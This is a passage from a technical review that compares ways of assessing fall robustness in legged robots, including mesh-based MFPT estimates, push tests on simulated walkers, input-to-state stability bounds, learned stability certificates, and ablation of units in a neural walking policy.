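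*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024) trained a policy for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy's memory is an LSTM that holds 256 numbers. When the robot walks steadily, these numbers repeat with the gait, and after a small push they return to their usual loop within one or two gait cycles. Including them in a mesh might therefore add far fewer than 256 dimensions.

A mesh that leaves out the network's memory might describe undisturbed walking fairly well but be badly wrong about falls, where a mesh is most useful. The robot could still walk with its memory frozen, although it slowed from 2.0 to 1.6 metres per second. When the researchers froze just seven memory cells, it recovered from strong sideways pushes in only 3 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent when the network was intact.

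Commands are easier to include, but they require many more simulations. With five settings each for forward speed, sideways speed and turning, there are 125 possible commands. If the operator can change the command at any step, each mesh point needs 2,625 simulations instead of 21. The method also can't handle a command to stand still, because it records the robot's state at footfalls and a standing robot has none. Recording at fixed intervals would avoid this.

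Terrain is the hardest part of extending mesh analysis to current robots. The ANYmal policy receives 140 depth readings of the ground beneath the robot. Even if each reading could take only two values, there would be about 10⁴² combinations, too many to mesh. An engineer would have to describe the terrain with a few numbers, such as a slope and a step height, and mesh only those. The resulting MFPT would apply only to terrain that those numbers can describe.

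Real-world tests avoid these choices, but they include few trials. Sun and colleagues' robot succeeded in 69 of 70 trials on seven kinds of terrain, failing once on stepping stones. That is impressive for a humanoid, but 70 trials are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent with any confidence.

### Pushing people and simulated walkers

Researchers can study a complex body without meshing it by pushing it and measuring how it responds. Park and colleagues did this with a simulated human figure that has 56 independent directions of movement. They compared it with people, using an earlier experiment in which someone pushed 29 healthy adults sideways as they walked along a line, either normally or with bent knees. They matched the participants' walking speeds, stride lengths and pushes in simulation, and ran 10,000 trials for each of four levels of crouching.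 They measured the walker's greatest distance from the line.

The learned policies did about as well as the people and clearly better than an older controller with hand-written balance rules. The comparison with people somewhat favours the simulated figure, because it has no explicit torque limits and doesn't get tired.

The results also depended on how stability was measured. Pushes late in a leg's swing moved the figure less far from the line but made it fall more often. Park and colleagues conclude that no single measure of stability is final. This applies to the MFPT too, which can't show whether a robot that stays on its feet drifts into the road each time someone bumps into it.

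Each of these trials contained one push, and the figure passed if it was still walking ten seconds later. The trials could not have revealed the falls that Talele and Byl found, which occur only after certain combinations of forward and backward pushes. However, mesh analysis could not have been applied to the 29 volunteers, and comparing a robot with people helps show whether it is robust enough for places where people walk.

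### Fewer simulations for each state

Er and Ankaralı keep the Markov chain but use fewer simulations to estimate its transition probabilities. Their method, the *unscented transformation*, runs 2n + 1 simulations, where n is the total number of variables describing the state and the random disturbances that may act on it. One simulation uses the central value of every variable, and each variable then gets two more, one with it shifted up by a set amount and one with it shifted down. The method then calculates the mean and spread of the results, assumes that the outcomes follow a bell curve, and uses that curve to estimate the probabilities.

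For a five-link biped with an HZD controller, n is 20, so each state needs 41 simulations, whereas the direct method used 10,000 random ones. Dividing up only the body's angular velocity also made the mesh much smaller. This velocity accounted for most of the variation in an undisturbed walk of 100 steps.

The loss of accuracy is visible in their simpler example, a hopper that moves only up and down:

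| Method | Simulations | λ₂ | Implied MFPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic simulation | 6.6 million | 0.9917 | about 120 hops |
| Unscented transformation | 660 | 0.9877 | about 81 hops |

The new method needed 10,000 times fewer simulations but underestimated the hopper's durability by about a third. A simpler method, which treats the effect of a disturbance as proportional to its size, gave the same λ₂ with 440 simulations. This hopper is nearly linear, so it is a weak test of any advantage the unscented transformation may have.

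Er and Ankaralı's method can handle many disturbances at once, which is its main advantage. If ten quantities were uncertain and each had three possible values, an ordinary mesh would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, simulations per state. The method's main weakness is its use of a single bell curve. After a hard push, a robot may either recover fully or fall, and a bell curve between these outcomes describes neither, whereas a mesh records them as two separate transitions. Er and Ankaralı's biped also had a designed controller, so it is not yet known how well one angular velocity could represent the whole state of a learned walker.

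### Guarantees against the worst case

An expected number of steps depends on how likely each disturbance is, which may be unknown. *Input-to-state stability* requires only a limit on how large the disturbances can be. Tucker and Ames (2023), in *An Input-to-State Stability Perspective on Robust Locomotion*, apply it to a simulated seven-link biped on ground whose height varies by at most δ in either direction. If xₖ is the robot's state at the kth touchdown and x* its state in the repeating gait, they look for constants M, α and γ, with α below 1, such that

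‖xₖ − x*‖ ≤ M αᵏ ‖x₀ − x*‖ + γδ

The first term on the right is the effect of the starting state, which shrinks with every step. The second is the largest lasting deviation that the uneven ground can cause. If this holds for all starting states in some region, and the robot never leaves the region, no sequence of bumps within the limit can make it fall.

Tucker and Ames compared two gaits, and their results show why one should not judge robustness from the repeating gait alone. Both gaits were stable on flat ground, and small deviations died away faster in one of them. On ground that varied by up to 1.5 cm, that gait failed after 13 steps, while the other lasted at least 500. They then verified the more robust gait for variations of up to 6 mm. The guarantee covers less than half the roughness that the robot survived in simulation, because it must allow for the worst possible sequence of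 bumps.

The required inequality was checked at random states rather than proved for all of them, so "verified" is a little strong. A complete proof would cover the states between a mesh's points, which a mesh cannot do. A mesh can still give an expected number of steps on ground rougher than the limit.

### Learned certificates

The gaits that Tucker and Ames studied came from conventional design. For a neural network policy, researchers can train another network to act as a *certificate*, a function that should show the closed loop is stable. Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, train a policy for a quadruped together with a network that outputs a matrix M(x) for each state x. If e is the robot's deviation from its intended motion, the matrix defines a measure of error

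V = eᵀM(x)e

and training penalises the networks wherever V does not shrink fast enough. If V always shrinks at a rate of at least α, motions that start apart draw together exponentially. A matrix that varies with the state can allow a joint's error to grow for a moment as long as the weighted total falls. Training took about two hours with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel.

The task was a handstand on a moving platform, not walking. The policy failed far less often than the same learning algorithm without the certificate, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives average failure rates of 10 and 89 per cent, while the table of 2,500 episodes gives 0 and 99 per cent. The real robot also kept its handstand in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which it had not encountered in training.

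The guarantee holds only in the region of states that training covered, and Zinage and colleagues assume that the robot never leaves this region. A strong push could move the robot outside it, and a study of falls is largely about what happens then. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics, so it does not account for the sudden changes in velocity when a foot strikes the ground.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that training a certificate does not guarantee that it satisfies its own conditions everywhere, and that certificates usually establish only that a system stays within a region or converges to some motion. A solver can check the conditions over a continuous region. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) does this for neural network certificates, but leaves systems with many dimensions to future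 work. A legged robot with a memory and a camera has far more dimensions than the systems checked there.

A certificate that passed such a check would be stronger evidence of safety than a mesh that contains no falls, because it would not depend on sampled states. But when the check fails, the engineer learns only that this certificate does not work, and the robot may still be safe. A mesh of the same policy would still estimate how often the robot falls and show which pushes cause the falls.

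### Silencing parts of the network

All these methods study the closed loop. To find which parts of a network produce a recovery, researchers can use *ablation*, a method from neuroscience that involves disabling some nerve cells and observing what the animal can no longer do. In the ANYmal study, the researchers held chosen units at their average value over a gait cycle, then pushed the robot sideways for 0.08 seconds with a force of 3.5 times its body weight.

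They first removed individual measurements from the controller's inputs. The robot never recovered without its measurement of sideways speed, and it recovered in 12 per cent of trials without its rate of roll. Removing the measurement of turning speed had no effect. When the robot had all its inputs and recovered, it swung its right hind leg far out to the side and planted the foot, much as people take a wider step after a sideways push.

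To find the units behind this step, they calculated how strongly each of the LSTM's outputs influenced the right hind hip during a push compared with ordinary walking. Freezing the four outputs whose influence changed most reduced the recovery rate from 100 to 42 per cent. The same calculation did not identify the important memory cells, so the researchers froze random groups of cells in hundreds of trials and looked for cells that were frozen unusually often when the robot fell. This identified the seven cells that, when frozen together, reduced the recovery rate to 3 per cent. Freezing random groups brought the rate close to that only when the groups included nearly all 128 memory cells.

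These experiments show that recovery from this push depends on those cells, which no mesh of the robot's states could reveal, but they don't show what the cells compute. A frozen unit may also disrupt the others by sending them a signal that does not fit the situation. The main tests used one kind of push at one moment of the gait. When the push came 0.2 seconds later, the intact network recovered only 5 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent, so there was little recovery to explain.

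One can also activate units instead of silencing them. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues record each unit's activity while the robot moves, and match the unit to the movement with the most similar rhythm, such as the rise and fall of the body. By setting matched units to chosen values, they made a simulated two-legged Cassie robot, trained only to move forward, crouch, walk on tiptoe or do a backflip. The backflip required units matched to height, pitch and knee force.

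That is good evidence that the units influence those movements, although a match in rhythm alone would prove little, because many signals in a walking robot share the rhythm of the gait. The evidence does not show whether the robot uses the same units to keep its balance. One could measure how much a group of units contributes to balance by freezing it, rebuilding the mesh and comparing the MFPTs of the two meshes. For the ANYmal policy, this would extend the ablation results from a single push to long sequences of pushes, provided the mesh included the rest of the memory.
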